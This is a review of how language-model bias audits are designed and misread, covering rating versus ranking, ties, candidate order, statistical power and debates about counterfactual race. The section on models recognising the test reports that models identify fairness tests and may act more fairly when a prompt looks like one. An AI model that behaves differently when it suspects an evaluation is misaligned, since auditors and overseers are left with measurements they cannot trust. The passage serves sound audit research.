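An auditor's design can distort a result, for example through an unrealistic test account. Audits of language models have revealed other sources of distortion, because auditors can give a model the same applications repeatedly and change only how they ask for a judgement. The answer format, the order of the candidates and the rule on ties can each create an apparent bias or hide a real one.

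### Rating people and ranking them

*FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) asked 14 models to judge 600 invented requests for help with rent, medical bills or education, with names that signalled race and gender. When the models rated one request at a time from 1 to 5, they gave Black claimants 0.09 points more than White claimants and Asian claimants 0.05 points more. When they ranked several requests side by side, they placed Asian claimants 0.067 positions behind White claimants and showed no difference between Black and White claimants. An auditor could therefore report that the same models favour Asian claimants or disfavour them, depending on whether the audit used ratings or rankings.

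Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested whether this reversal also occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage. In each domain, they gave each of 12 nameless applications 40 different names, ten for each of four racial groups. Five models (Kimi K3, Claude Sonnet 5, Qwen3.5-397B, GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.1 Pro) rated the applications from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions about them and ranked them in sets of four. The study used 40,726 requests, including those for several extra tests.

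They planned 36 comparisons, covering three domains, three formats and four pairs of groups: Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants each against White applicants, and women against men. None was significant after correction for the number of tests. Their main test, fixed before they collected any data, was whether the difference between Black and White job applicants changed from rating to ranking. It changed by 0.01 standard deviations (95 per cent interval −0.15 to +0.17).

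That test looked at the wrong group, since Lukk had found a reversal for Asian claimants and no ranking penalty for Black ones. For Asian job applicants the change was −0.02 standard deviations, but the interval ran from −0.29 to +0.24, wide enough to include a reversal of the size Lukk reported. Vohra and Ravikiran also reran Lukk's own requests on their five models. The results were in the same directions as Lukk's, but both intervals included zero. The reversal may depend on something particular to charity requests, or it may be too small for these tests to confirm.

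### What a null result rules out

A finding of no significant difference is informative only if the audit could have detected a difference large enough to matter. For each of their tests, Vohra and Ravikiran report the smallest effect that the test would detect 80 per cent of the time, which is about 2.8 times the standard error.

| Test | Smallest detectable effect | In standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
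| Hiring, yes or no | 0.47 percentage points | 0.01 |
| Hiring, rating | 0.064 points | 0.05 |
| Hiring, ranking | 0.251 positions | 0.22 |
| Hiring, ranking with extra data | 0.074 positions | 0.07 |
| Lending, ranking | 0.132 positions | 0.12 |
| Triage, ranking | 0.232 positions | 0.21 |

A penalty of 0.067 positions is smaller than every ranking figure in the table, so the first round of ranking data would probably have missed it. The researchers then collected four times as much new ranking data for hiring, combined it with the first round and ran an equivalence test.

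An ordinary significance test checks whether the data rule out an effect of zero. An equivalence test checks whether they rule out any effect as large as a chosen margin. The auditor sets the margin, calculates a 90 per cent interval and checks that all of it lies inside the margin. (The interval is 90 per cent because the method combines two one-sided tests at 5 per cent each.) Vohra and Ravikiran set the margin at 0.067 positions. Their estimate for Black job applicants was +0.008 with a standard error of 0.027:

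0.008 ± 1.645 × 0.027 = −0.036 to +0.052

The whole interval lies within 0.067 of zero, so the test rules out a ranking penalty that large for Black job applicants. The test doesn't rule out one for Asian applicants, although the margin came from Lukk's result for Asian claimants, and it doesn't cover lending or triage. The researchers disclose that they decided to collect the extra data after seeing the first estimate.

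Vohra and Ravikiran also added known disparities to the triage rankings as planted controls. Their analysis estimated a disparity of 0.50 as 0.48, 0.25 as 0.19, 0.10 as 0.08, and 0.05 as 0.03. The intervals for the two smallest disparities included zero, so the controls don't show that the analysis could detect effects as small as the ones in dispute. Because the disparities were added to the rankings themselves, the controls test the statistics but not whether a model's answers would respond to a change in an application.

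### Answers too coarse to show a difference

Changing the application tests the whole audit, including the model's answers. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) did this in *Can AI Judge You?* with 210 résumés for 14 jobs in India. They started with a résumé that met every requirement of a job, then removed up to three required qualifications or added up to three preferred ones. Fifteen experts compared pairs of these résumés, and about 80 per cent of their judgements agreed with the intended order. Four models judged each résumé 20 times in each format. The table shows for how many of the 14 jobs the average judgement fell after qualifications were removed.

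| Model | One removed, yes or no | One removed, score out of 100 | Three removed, yes or no | Three removed, score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M3 | 1 | 12 | 5 | 13 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 7 | 11 | 12 | 14 |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 0 | 11 | 2 | 14 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 10 | 14 | 11 | 14 |

The comparison slightly favors the scores, because an average score can fall by chance in about half the jobs, while a yes-or-no answer often doesn't change at all. But chance can't explain a fall in 14 out of 14 jobs. Nemotron's yes-or-no answers never changed when a candidate lost one or even two required qualifications. An audit that swapped names and asked for yes-or-no answers would be very unlikely to find a gap, even if the model's scores for the same candidates differed.

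Name tests by Roy and colleagues show how a yes-or-no audit can miss differences in scores. The researchers compared scores for ten groups of names, male and female for each of five ethnic groups, and found 29 significant differences, all in Nemotron. For one surgeon's résumé, the median score was 78 with Hispanic male names and 85 with South Asian female names. Nemotron's yes-or-no answers correspond to a cut-off of about 56, so it would have accepted both groups, and a yes-or-no audit would have found no gap. The researchers' conclusion that there was "little or no bias" in any of the models seems too generous to Nemotron.

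They found no significant difference between surnames associated with India's Scheduled Castes and Tribes and other surnames.

Chen and Xiao ran into the same problem with yes-or-no shortlisting in *Beyond the Name*. Most of their nine models advanced every candidate, so no disparity could appear in those models' decisions.

### Testing many comparisons at once

If an auditor runs 36 independent tests at the 5 per cent level and no real effects exist, the chance of at least one false alarm is 84 per cent. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides 5 per cent by the number of tests, so each p-value here must be below 0.0014. Roy and colleagues used Holm's version, which applies that threshold to the smallest p-value, divides 5 per cent by 35 for the next smallest, and so on until a p-value misses its threshold.

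Vohra and Ravikiran used the Benjamini-Hochberg method, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported findings. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the one in place k with:

k × 0.05 ÷ 36

The largest k that passes determines how many results count as significant.

One result came close to significance after correction. In lending, the models rated Black applicants 0.045 points higher than White ones, with an interval from 0.016 to 0.074. The p-value was about 0.002, which would easily be significant in a study with one test. Here it needed to be below 0.0014, or below 0.0028 if a second result was too. The hiring ratings also favoured Black applicants, by 0.047 points, while the triage ratings showed almost no difference. Correction reduces false alarms but can miss real effects, and a small advantage for Black applicants in ratings seems more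 likely than none. Vohra and Ravikiran acknowledge that interpretation.

No correction can turn examples that an auditor picks after seeing the data into reliable evidence. Roy and colleagues point out that GPT-OSS-120B scored a weakened IT résumé at 55 for "Pooja Nadar" and 78 for "Pooja Duraisamy". With 80 names per résumé, some pair of scores will usually be far apart, so such examples are useful only for suggesting a new test.

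### The order of the candidates

In Vohra and Ravikiran's rankings, the candidate listed first gained 0.11 positions, or 0.094 standard deviations. The largest demographic difference in the same rankings was 0.049 standard deviations. The interval for the gap between these two effects includes zero, so the effect of listing order was at least comparable to any demographic effect, but not reliably larger.

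Chen and Xiao also found that models favoured the first résumé, and did so much more strongly when they had to choose one of two. Roy and colleagues found the opposite. Nemotron chose the stronger of two résumés 58 per cent more often when it came second, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro did so 45 per cent more often. In lists of four, the strongest candidate did best in last place. Since the direction of the effect varies, auditors have to balance the order of the résumés because they can't correct for it by subtracting a standard amount.

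Vohra and Ravikiran did this with a design called a Graeco-Latin square. The table shows an example for four sets of applications, where 1 is the strongest application and 4 the weakest.

| Set | Listed first | Listed second | Listed third | Listed fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | White, 1 | Black, 2 | Hispanic, 3 | Asian, 4 |
| B | Black, 3 | White, 4 | Asian, 1 | Hispanic, 2 |
| C | Hispanic, 4 | Asian, 3 | White, 2 | Black, 1 |
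| D | Asian, 2 | Hispanic, 1 | Black, 4 | White, 3 |

Each group appears once in every position and once at every level of quality. Any advantage from coming first therefore goes equally to all four groups, and no single set looks like a test of race.

Balancing the order of candidates prevents order from creating a gap between groups, but it can't reveal a preference that didn't affect the model's choices. If a model always chooses the first candidate, a balanced audit will show every group winning half the time, even if the same model would strongly favour one group in another format.

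### Forbidding or permitting ties

Chen and Xiao gave nine models pairs of résumés that differed only in a section on activities and interests. When the models had to choose between a minority-coded résumé and an Anglo one, they selected minority candidates at 0.39 times the rate of Anglo candidates. In head-to-head choices, that would mean the minority candidate won about 28 per cent of the time. When Chen and Xiao allowed ties, seven of the nine models declared a tie in at least 94 per cent of comparisons, and the disparity disappeared.

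They call the ratio spurious and attribute it to the format. As evidence, they cite the preference for the first résumé and another set of forced choices, in which only one of the two résumés had the extra section. The models chose the résumé with the extra section 58.8 to 63.4 per cent of the time when the section was ethnically coded and 64.8 per cent of the time when it was culturally neutral, so the models seem to favour fuller résumés. In these choices, the ratio between the least and most favoured groups was 0.93, far from 0.39.

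But "spurious" goes too far. Running each pair in both orders cancels out a preference for the first résumé, as Chen and Xiao did in their main comparisons. A preference for fuller résumés can't explain a choice between two candidates who both have the extra section. A forced choice may reveal a preference too weak to appear when the model can declare a tie, or it may reflect how well each section was written. Chen and Xiao wrote only two versions for each group and level of explicitness, too few to tell which explanation is right.

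The right rule depends on how an employer will use the model. If candidates are tied for the last interview slot, even a weak preference will decide who gets it.

Permitting ties doesn't always remove a disparity. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (Tan, Khoo and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on résumés with markers of ethnicity and gender in Singapore, such as languages and hobbies. The study permitted ties and ran every comparison in both orders. On average, the win rates of the most and least favoured groups still differed by about 6.5 percentage points, with Chinese men usually at the top and Indian candidates near the bottom. Some markers, such as a robotics club, might reasonably impress an employer. But when the study changed only the candidate's languages, the Chinese version still won most often in all four models tested, although none of the jobs required a particular language.

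### A gap that came from the schedule

Vohra and Ravikiran also tested whether rewording the instructions would change the hiring ratings. With one new wording, the models appeared to rate Black applicants 0.32 standard deviations below White ones, a gap several times as large as any racial gap in the main experiment.

The two groups had received different applications. Under the original wording, the applications that now carried Black names averaged a rating of 2.96, and those that now carried White names averaged 3.39. That 0.43-point difference accounts for the whole new gap, which was 0.42 points before conversion to standard deviations. When the researchers compared ratings of the same applications, the effect of the new wording on the racial gap was −0.01. They then reassigned the names so that every application had the same number from each group, and the effect was +0.01.

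The error came from how the schedule matched names to applications. The numbers 12 and 40 share a common factor of 4, so a program that cycles through 12 applications and 40 names together pairs each application with only ten of the names. The main experiment avoided this by pairing every application with every name. Readers can catch such an error if the auditor publishes the average quality of the applications each group received, as Vohra and Ravikiran did.

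### When a model recognises the test

A transparent audit puts applications side by side that are identical except for names associated with different groups. In Vohra and Ravikiran's study, the models ranked all four applications equally in every such comparison. They did the same whenever the applications differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, so the equal ranks may not be evidence of fairness between groups. The instructions permitted ties, and the applications were equally good. When the applications varied in quality, the models never tied all four.

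To find out whether the models recognised the test, the researchers showed each model its earlier request and asked what it was for, once with a list of possible answers and once without. The table shows how often the models identified the request as a test of fairness or bias.

| What the model had judged | With a list of answers | In its own words |
|---|---|---|
| Identical applications, names of different races | 100% | 89% |
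| Identical applications, different hobbies or neighbourhoods | 100% | 89% |
| Applications of varying quality, different races | 70% | 2% |
| Applications of varying quality, all from one group | 74% | 5% |
| A single application | 50% | 0% |

The list clearly suggested the answer, since the models picked "fairness test" for most comparisons in which race didn't vary. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) also found that the choice of questions affects the result. In *EvalDetectBench*, they asked 12 models to tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. Given one of each, the models would rate the test as more test-like 76 to 89 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. A poorly chosen set of questions could lower a model's result by up to eight points.

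A model may behave better when a prompt looks like a test. In *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, Gao and Kreiss (2025) asked six models to complete sentences about people with various physical traits. When the prompt mentioned gender or resembled a test question, the models shifted from "he" towards "they". In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) had coding agents grade answers that all came from one model but carried the names of different models. The agents gave higher marks to answers labelled as the work of more capable models. An instruction to grade fairly removed this bias in Claude Code but not in OpenAI's Codex.

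Lukk suspects that something similar happened when models divided $10,000 among claimants. When the requests differed only in names associated with different races, the typical model split the money equally every time. When the requests also described different situations, equal splits fell to 2 per cent and the average racial gap rose from $36 to $121. Lukk notes that the models rarely split the money equally when otherwise identical people needed help for different reasons, and infers that the equal splits were specific to race and gender. But many people would accept the cause of someone's need as a reason to give more or less. A hobby is a better comparison, and Vohra and Ravikiran's models treated hobbies just as they treated race.

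The rise to $121 may also be partly chance. Lukk averaged the size of each model's gap and ignored its direction, so random differences raise the average instead of cancelling out. Varied requests leave plenty of room for these differences, which equal splits rule out. A placebo comparison between arbitrary groups of people of the same race would show how much of the $121 to expect by chance.

An easily recognized audit therefore can't distinguish a model with no preference from one that has a preference but treats people equally in an obvious test. Vohra and Ravikiran couldn't separate these explanations, because identical applications and recognition of the test always occurred together. Auditors can avoid this problem by varying the quality of the applications or by submitting them one at a time, since no model's unprompted output identified a single application as a test of bias.

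### Why Gao and colleagues found gaps

These null results seem to conflict with Gao and colleagues' finding that nine of 13 recent models favoured Black-coded names. Only Qwen3.5-397B appears in both studies. It favoured Black-coded names by 1.04 percentage points in Gao and colleagues' paired test.

The studies' results on ratings are compatible. A gap of 1.04 percentage points in a yes-or-no decision is about 0.02 standard deviations, and Vohra and Ravikiran's rating test could reliably detect only gaps of 0.05 or more. Their estimate for Qwen was 0.03, in the same direction.

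The yes-or-no results are harder to reconcile. Vohra and Ravikiran found that the five models together favoured White job applicants by 0.2 points, with an interval from 0.5 points in favour of White applicants to 0.2 points in favour of Black applicants. Their test could reliably detect effects as small as 0.47 points, and seven of the nine gaps in the other study were larger than that.

But the result looks precise because the decisions rarely changed. The five models made 600 decisions about Black applicants and 600 about White ones, so a gap of 0.2 points is a difference of about one decision. Most of the 12 applications were probably clear acceptances or rejections, so changing the name could not change the decision. In Gao and colleagues' test, changing the name changed Qwen's decision in 5.6 per cent of pairs. If decisions had changed that often in Vohra and Ravikiran's study, 600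 pairs would have been enough to reliably detect only gaps of about 2.7 points or more. Detecting Qwen's gap of 1.04 points would have taken about 4,000 pairs, and Gao and colleagues had 24,024.

The context given in the prompt may matter too. Vohra and Ravikiran used a bare instruction, while the prompt in the other study gave the model the role of a hiring manager and named the firm, job and location. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found racial gaps below 2 per cent in four open models with simple prompts. Adding a company's name, its location and a description of its culture raised one model's gap to 11 per cent. The same kind of context produced gaps of 6 to 9 per cent in GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. These gaps disappeared when the models had to reason before answering, but returned when they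 were told to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates. All the gaps favoured Black applicants, as in Gao and colleagues' study.

Some recent models therefore probably favour Black-coded names slightly when a candidate is borderline, but Vohra and Ravikiran's applications were unlikely to reveal that preference. Evidence also suggests that some models have real gender preferences. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) describes a study by Rozado in which nearly all of 22 models preferred women across 70 professions.

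### What to check in an audit

A reader who wants to know how far to trust an audit can look for the following:

1. Repeat-run noise, measured and reported.
2. A planted control in the input. Removing a required qualification should lower a candidate's result in the same format that the auditor uses to test names.
3. Borderline cases. If nearly everyone passes or fails whatever the name, a small gap in decisions says little about close calls.
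4. A margin for "no bias". The auditor states in advance what size of gap would matter, and the interval excludes it.
5. The full list of comparisons. It shows which ones the auditor planned, how many there were and how the auditor corrected for that number.
6. Balanced order, with the effect of position reported separately.
7. The same applications for every group, or a table showing that their average quality was equal.
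8. The format, tie rule and context that the employer or platform actually uses. If the real system ranks candidates and must choose one, an audit of individual ratings doesn't settle how it treats them.

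## What a changed ranking shows about bias

Perturbation audits alone don't supply the evidence needed for four conclusions that readers tend to draw from them, though each is sometimes right. Readers conclude that the system is biased if its output changed and fair if it didn't. They also assume that an effect will be the same size in everyday use as in the test, and that the algorithm caused any related harm in society.

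### When the output moves

*Selective Post-hoc Bias Mitigation via Counterfactual Sensitivity* (Shithy, Stratigi and Stefanidis, 2026) defines a prediction as biased if it changes when a protected attribute changes and everything else stays fixed. The researchers trained a model on the MovieLens-1M ratings to predict whether a user would like a film, then swapped the user's gender. The prediction changed in 4.3 per cent of cases, at almost the same rate for men and women.

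The equal rates don't show the direction of the changes. The model is a logistic regression, which adds a fixed number of points for each feature of the user and the film and predicts "liked" if the total is high enough. As described, it has no term that combines gender with genre. Being female therefore adds or subtracts the same amount for every film, and every changed prediction favours the same sex. Swapping a user's gender changes some of the yes-or-no predictions, but it would not change the order of that user's films in a ranking based on the same scores.

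When swapping a person's gender changes the prediction, Shithy and colleagues replace the original prediction with the one for the other gender. If a woman would have got "liked" and an otherwise identical man "not liked", the woman now gets "not liked" and the man gets "liked". This reverses the disparity, so swapping gender again would still change 4.3 per cent of predictions. They report a fall to 2.3 per cent, which the published rule doesn't explain.

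A change in ranking is good evidence of bias when it is larger than the noise, consistently favours one group, and comes from an attribute that ought not to affect the result. An audit can establish the first two conditions but not the third. Almost everyone agrees that race ought not to affect hiring. For film recommendations, the auditor also has to find out which list serves the user better, and Ma and colleagues note that this depends on estimating people's preferences accurately.

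### Whether a user would prefer someone else's list

One way to find out is to show people each other's recommendations. Do, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2022), in *Online Certification of Preference-Based Fairness for Personalized Recommender Systems*, call a recommender envy-free if no user would be better off with another user's recommendations. For every pair of users m and n:

value to m of n's recommendations ≤ value to m of m's own recommendations + ε

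Here ε is a small tolerance. Suppose Ana and Ben each get a list of ten jobs, with no job on both lists. If Ana would apply for three jobs on her own list and six on Ben's, she has reason to envy him. If she would apply for six on her own and two on his, she has no reason to, even though the lists are completely different.

The alternatives handle this case badly. Requiring the same list for everyone ignores what people want. Requiring equal satisfaction means comparing one person's satisfaction with another's, and if the catalogue can't serve someone's tastes well, the only way to achieve equality is to make other people's lists worse.

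Ana's past clicks can't show how she would respond to Ben's list, because she has never seen most of those jobs. So the auditor sometimes gives her the recommendations the system would have made for Ben in the same situation, and records how she responds. The test continues until the auditor can say, at a chosen confidence level, either that some other user's recommendations suit her better or that no other user's are better by more than ε. Throughout the test, a safeguard keeps her average result above a set fraction of its usual level.

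Comparing every pair of users on a large platform would take too long. Do and colleagues therefore also define a looser standard that tolerates a few envious users and ignores better lists if very few people receive them. Under this standard, the number of comparisons per user doesn't depend on the size of the platform. For example, if more than 5 per cent of other users have lists that Ana would prefer, a random sample of 59 users will include at least one of them 95 per cent of the time.

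This kind of audit needs the platform's cooperation, and Do and colleagues, three of whom worked at Meta, note that the auditor must also resolve questions of privacy and research ethics. Finding that a system is envy-free doesn't show that its recommendations are good, since a system that gives everyone the same terrible list is envy-free. If Ana ignores engineering jobs because she has learned not to expect one, her clicks will also show no envy of an engineer's list.

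Envy-freeness also protects only the people who receive recommendations, and it can conflict with fairness to the people being recommended. Suppose a rule gives each type of music exposure in proportion to how much a listener likes it. Someone who rates jazz at 1 and folk at 0.5 must get two-thirds jazz and one-third folk, a list with an average value of 0.83 to them. A listener who likes only jazz gets only jazz, and the first listener would prefer that list, which is worth 1 to them. Researchers know less about bias against the people behind the items, such as musicians, partly because, as Ma and colleagues point out, their protected attributes are rarely on record.

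### When the output doesn't move

Suppose 100 women and 100 equally qualified men apply for jobs. The employer's software rejects anyone with a year's gap in employment and accepts everyone else.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Applicants with an employment gap | 40 | 10 |
| Selected | 60 | 90 |
| Decisions that change when the auditor swaps the name | 0 | 0 |

A name-swapping audit would find no difference, even though the software selects 60 per cent of the women and 90 per cent of the men. That result is good evidence against disparate treatment, because a man and a woman with the same file get the same answer. It can't rule out that the employer chose the rule in order to exclude women. It is also no evidence against disparate impact, since the rule excludes women at four times the rate of men.

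A perturbation can still expose the rule if the auditor changes the right input. Adding a gap to a file without one turns every acceptance into a rejection. The auditor can then combine this result with data on real applicants:

difference in selection rates = effect of a gap × (share of women with a gap − share of men with a gap) = 1 × (0.40 − 0.10) = 0.30

The test measures how a gap affects selection, but population data are needed to find the shares of women and men who have one. If a gap lowered an applicant's chance of selection by 20 percentage points instead of ruling them out, the selection rates for women and men would differ by six percentage points.

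In this example, the applicants are equally qualified by assumption. In a real dispute, the employer might say that people with gaps do the job less well, and performance records could test that claim. But the employer has no such records for people it rejected. It could collect them by ignoring the rule for a random sample of applicants, then compare how the new employees with and without gaps perform.

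*Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) proposes a stricter test than a name swap. It defines a decision as fair to a person if the decision would have been the same had that person belonged to a different demographic group. A name swap leaves the gap in a woman's file, whereas the stricter test requires the auditor to ask whether she would have had the gap if she had been a man. If the women would have had gaps at the men's rate, about 30 of the 40 would have had none, and the rule is unfair to them. To apply this test, the auditor needs a causal model of how sex affects careers, which testing the software cannot provide.

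In real applications, a model can give higher scores to names from one group yet select that group's applicants at a lower rate. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, used 801 applications for teaching jobs in a Texas school district. They made eight versions of each, one for every combination of four racial groups and two genders, and had eight language models score them from 1 to 5. The models generally gave moderately higher scores to the versions with Black, Hispanic and Asian names than to those with White names.

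But when GPT-3.5 scored the original applications and Gaebler and colleagues counted a 4 or 5 as a pass, White applicants passed more often. When only a 5 counted, Black and Hispanic applicants did better, though that estimate is imprecise. The models are now obsolete, but the study still shows that pass rates, unlike a name swap, also reflect everything else in the files.

Removing names and pronouns had little effect on the differences in pass rates. Gaebler and colleagues warn that if a system never sees names, a name swap that finds no effect provides only "limited assurances", because a model can often infer an applicant's background from the rest of the file. A name swap would also miss cases where lists are less stable for some users than for others. Oh and colleagues, for example, found less stable lists among users whose choices their models predicted badly.

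### What else changes with a name

Yashwant and colleagues make the standard argument that paired tests can identify causes because they hold every job-relevant attribute fixed. In *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, Kohler-Hausmann (2019) argues that this reasoning rests on a misunderstanding of what race is.

Kohler-Hausmann, a professor of law and sociology at Yale, takes the constructivist view that race is a social status as well as a physical trait, and that slavery, segregation and other practices created this status. On this view, a person's race affects how others interpret everything else about them. If an auditor gives a Black and a White applicant the same high school diploma, an employer may read the two diplomas differently, because segregation and neglect have left many Black neighbourhoods with worse schools. A diploma from a well-known, mostly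 White school might prompt other assumptions about the Black applicant. Kohler-Hausmann concludes that "there is no race-neutral way of proffering credentials".

Kohler-Hausmann's title refers to a comedy sketch in which Eddie Murphy goes out in white make-up and a shopkeeper gives him a newspaper for free. Kohler-Hausmann accepts that he would have had to pay without the make-up. But a shopkeeper who disliked freckles could charge freckled customers more, which would be strange but not racist. Murphy's case is discrimination because of the social meaning of being Black or White, together with a moral view about how shopkeepers should treat people. So Kohler-Hausmann accepts audit studies as evidence of discrimination, but thinks they persuade people because most of us already agree that the applicants deserve equal treatment.

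*What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020) applies the argument to causal models of fairness. Its main example is graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s, when the university accepted 44 per cent of men and 35 per cent of women. Women were accepted at about the same rate as men within departments, but they applied more often to departments that were harder to get into. A causal analyst would separate the direct effect of sex on admission from its indirect effect through the choice of department.

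This separation requires modularity, the assumption that one causal link can change while the others stay the same. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that this assumption fails for sex, because part of what sex means in our society is that more men than women apply to study mathematics. They compare isolating the effect of sex to measuring the effect of being Catholic after removing Mass, the pope and the resurrection. Those beliefs and practices make Catholicism what it is rather than result from it, so it isn't clear what would be left to measure.

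*The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) reaches a similar conclusion about fairness tests in general and argues that these tests may need an incoherent theory of what race is.

### Testing a signal

Several philosophers and social scientists have tried to defend the paired test. *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination* (Weinberger, 2023) discusses two earlier attempts. Greiner and Rubin propose that such experiments change the employer's perception of race, not race itself. Sen and Wasow describe race as a "bundle of sticks", a set of components that includes some an experimenter can change, such as a name.

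Weinberger's own answer is that a name is a signal, and that it matters for the information an employer would normally get from it. Bertrand and Mullainathan dropped names that people didn't read as Black because they weren't studying prejudice against particular names. Weinberger compares this to art. A researcher can test whether authenticity affects an artwork's price by changing the evidence that buyers see, even though nobody can turn a forgery into an original and the value people place on originals is a social convention.

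Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, try to keep race itself as a cause. Suppose a bird has learned to peck at anything red. Changing an object from red to blue also changes its exact shade, say from crimson to cyan. Redness still makes the bird peck, because every shade of red has the same effect. In the same way, race could be a higher-level description of someone's ancestry, appearance, name, schooling and so on. On this view, a name swap tests the effect of race if different ways of changing these details would have roughly the same effect on the decision.

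An auditor can partly check that condition by changing the name, a club membership and a neighbourhood in separate tests. If all three move the score in the same direction, the auditor can reasonably say that the system responds to race. If only the neighbourhood does, the auditor should report an effect of neighbourhood.

In *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters* (2024), Hu and Kohler-Hausmann replied to the argument about perception. Suppose a prosecutor reads the files of a Black person and a White person, neither of whom has been arrested before. If the prosecutor knows that police arrest Black people more often, a clean record may seem more impressive in the Black person's file. If both arrests took place in Brownsville, a low-income and largely Black part of Brooklyn, the files match on location, but the White person seems out of place. Choosing which details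 should match is therefore a moral decision about which similarities entitle people to equal treatment. They say they don't dispute the conclusions of much of the existing audit research, including the two field experiments on employers.

If software gives the same file a lower score when the name changes from Emily to Lakisha, the score depends on the name. Disputes over such a result are mostly about whether to call it discrimination. Calling it discrimination assumes that files differing only in the name deserve the same score. Most people accept that assumption for job applications, and an auditor should simply state it.

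The objection matters more in practice when the matched details mean different things for different groups. A language model might associate a gap in a woman's employment with raising children, and the same gap in a man's with illness or prison. An auditor should test a woman's name and a man's name, each with and without the gap, and report all four results.

Gaebler and colleagues removed references to spouses and children, and gave every applicant one of three large Texas universities because a historically Black college would have contradicted a White name. These changes kept the files consistent, but also removed some of the ways race and sex show up in real applications.

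Whether a person's sex affected a decision can depend on which characteristics are matched in the comparison. Weinberger describes a debate about a man whose employer fires him for being married to a man. He lost his job because of his sex if he is compared with a woman married to a man, but his sex made no difference if he is compared with a woman married to a woman, who would also have been fired. An auditor who changes the sex of a user who has mentioned a husband must likewise choose whether to keep the husband or change him to a wife.

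### Groups that vary by different amounts

In 1993 the economists James Heckman and Peter Siegelman raised a statistical objection to audits of employers. According to Kohler-Hausmann's summary of Heckman's criticism, these studies ignore that some groups vary more than others in traits that the employer can see but the researcher can't.

Suppose an employer interviews anyone whose total quality reaches a fixed standard. Total quality is the sum of the qualifications that the auditor sets and a hidden part, such as how well a tester comes across in person. The hidden part averages zero in both groups, but its standard deviation is 1 in group A and 2 in group B. The table shows the share of applicants who get interviews. In the last column, the employer also subtracts 0.4 points from everyone in group B.

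| Qualifications set by the auditor | Group A | Group B, no penalty | Group B, 0.4-point penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point below the standard | 15.9% | 30.9% | 24.2% |
| 1 point above the standard | 84.1% | 69.1% | 61.8% |

With no penalty, the employer applies the same standard to everyone, yet an audit with weak applicants would find a gap in favour of group B and one with strong applicants would find a gap against it. Weak applicants get an interview only if their hidden part is unusually good, and strong applicants miss out only if it is unusually bad. Both extremes are more common in group B.

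An employer cannot see the hidden part of an applicant in a written application, but may still have beliefs about it. The percentages in the first two columns are then the employer's estimates of the chance that an applicant is good enough. An employer who interviews anyone with at least a 25 per cent chance would interview the weak applicants from group B but not those from group A. Many people would call this discrimination too, since the employer is judging individuals by their group. The critique therefore weakens claims that an employer is hostile more than it weakens claims of unequal treatment.

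The economist David Neumark published a correction in 2012. It requires an audit in which the quality of the résumés varies, and it works in three steps, shown here with group A and the penalised group B:

1. Convert each interview rate into a distance from the cut-off, in standard deviations. For group A, 15.9 and 84.1 per cent become −1 and +1. For group B, 24.2 and 61.8 per cent become −0.7 and +0.3.
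2. Compare how much a better résumé helps. The same two-point improvement moves group A by 2 and group B by 1. If the improvement is worth the same in both groups, the hidden part must vary twice as much in group B.
3. Put both groups on the same scale by doubling group B's distances, which gives −1.4 and +0.6. Both are 0.4 below group A's, which is the penalty.

The raw rates for weak applicants would have suggested that the employer favoured group B. When Neumark applied the method to Bertrand and Mullainathan's data, the evidence of discrimination against Black applicants became stronger.

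The second step assumes that a better résumé is worth the same in both groups, and Kohler-Hausmann's diploma example gives a reason to doubt this. An auditor who varies several qualifications can check whether each one implies the same ratio between the groups. This check would reveal a single misleading qualification, but not a discount the employer applies equally to all of them.

Heckman and Siegelman's critique mostly doesn't apply to an algorithm whose only input is the submitted file. The auditor controls that entire input, so applicants have no unobserved traits that could affect the ranking. If two files differ only in the name, any difference in their rankings beyond the variation between repeated runs comes from the name.

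But a model that learned from past hiring decisions might reproduce the pattern in the table, favouring group B among weak applicants and group A among strong ones. The name would then have a real effect, and an audit that used only strong résumés would get the direction of that effect wrong for everyone else. The critique applies again if the software looks up information outside the file, such as a public profile, or if a person interviews the applicants it selects.

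### From the test to everyday use

An audit's average effect depends on the mix of cases the auditor chose. Suppose swapping a name changes the selection rate by four percentage points for borderline applicants and has no effect on anyone else. If 80 per cent of the test résumés are borderline, the audit will report an effect of 3.2 points. If only 10 per cent of the employer's real applicants are borderline, the effect in use is 0.4 points. The auditor can correct for this by weighting the results:

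effect in use = sum over types of applicant of (share of real applicants × effect in the test)

The correction needs data about real applicants, and it can't help with types of applicant that the audit left out.

The setting of an audit can also affect its result. Gaebler and colleagues reworded their instructions to GPT-3.5 four times by translating them into another language and back. They also left out the interview transcripts, and replaced the racially diverse Texas district with a mostly White one in West Virginia. The disparities stayed broadly similar. But other studies from the same period found disparities in the opposite direction, and Gaebler and colleagues recommend auditing each use separately.

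Many systems also work in stages, and an audit of one stage can miss what happens in another. Suppose 1,000 equally qualified people apply for a job, and 400 of them are women. A keyword search passes 100 of them, only ten of whom are women, to a ranking model. If the model ignores sex, the top 20 will contain two women on average instead of eight. An auditor who swapped names only in the ranking model's inputs would find nothing wrong. Rezk and colleagues cite search engine research that found fairer re-ranking is unlikely to fully correct bias from the first stage. An auditor should therefore submit applications to the first stage and follow them through the last.

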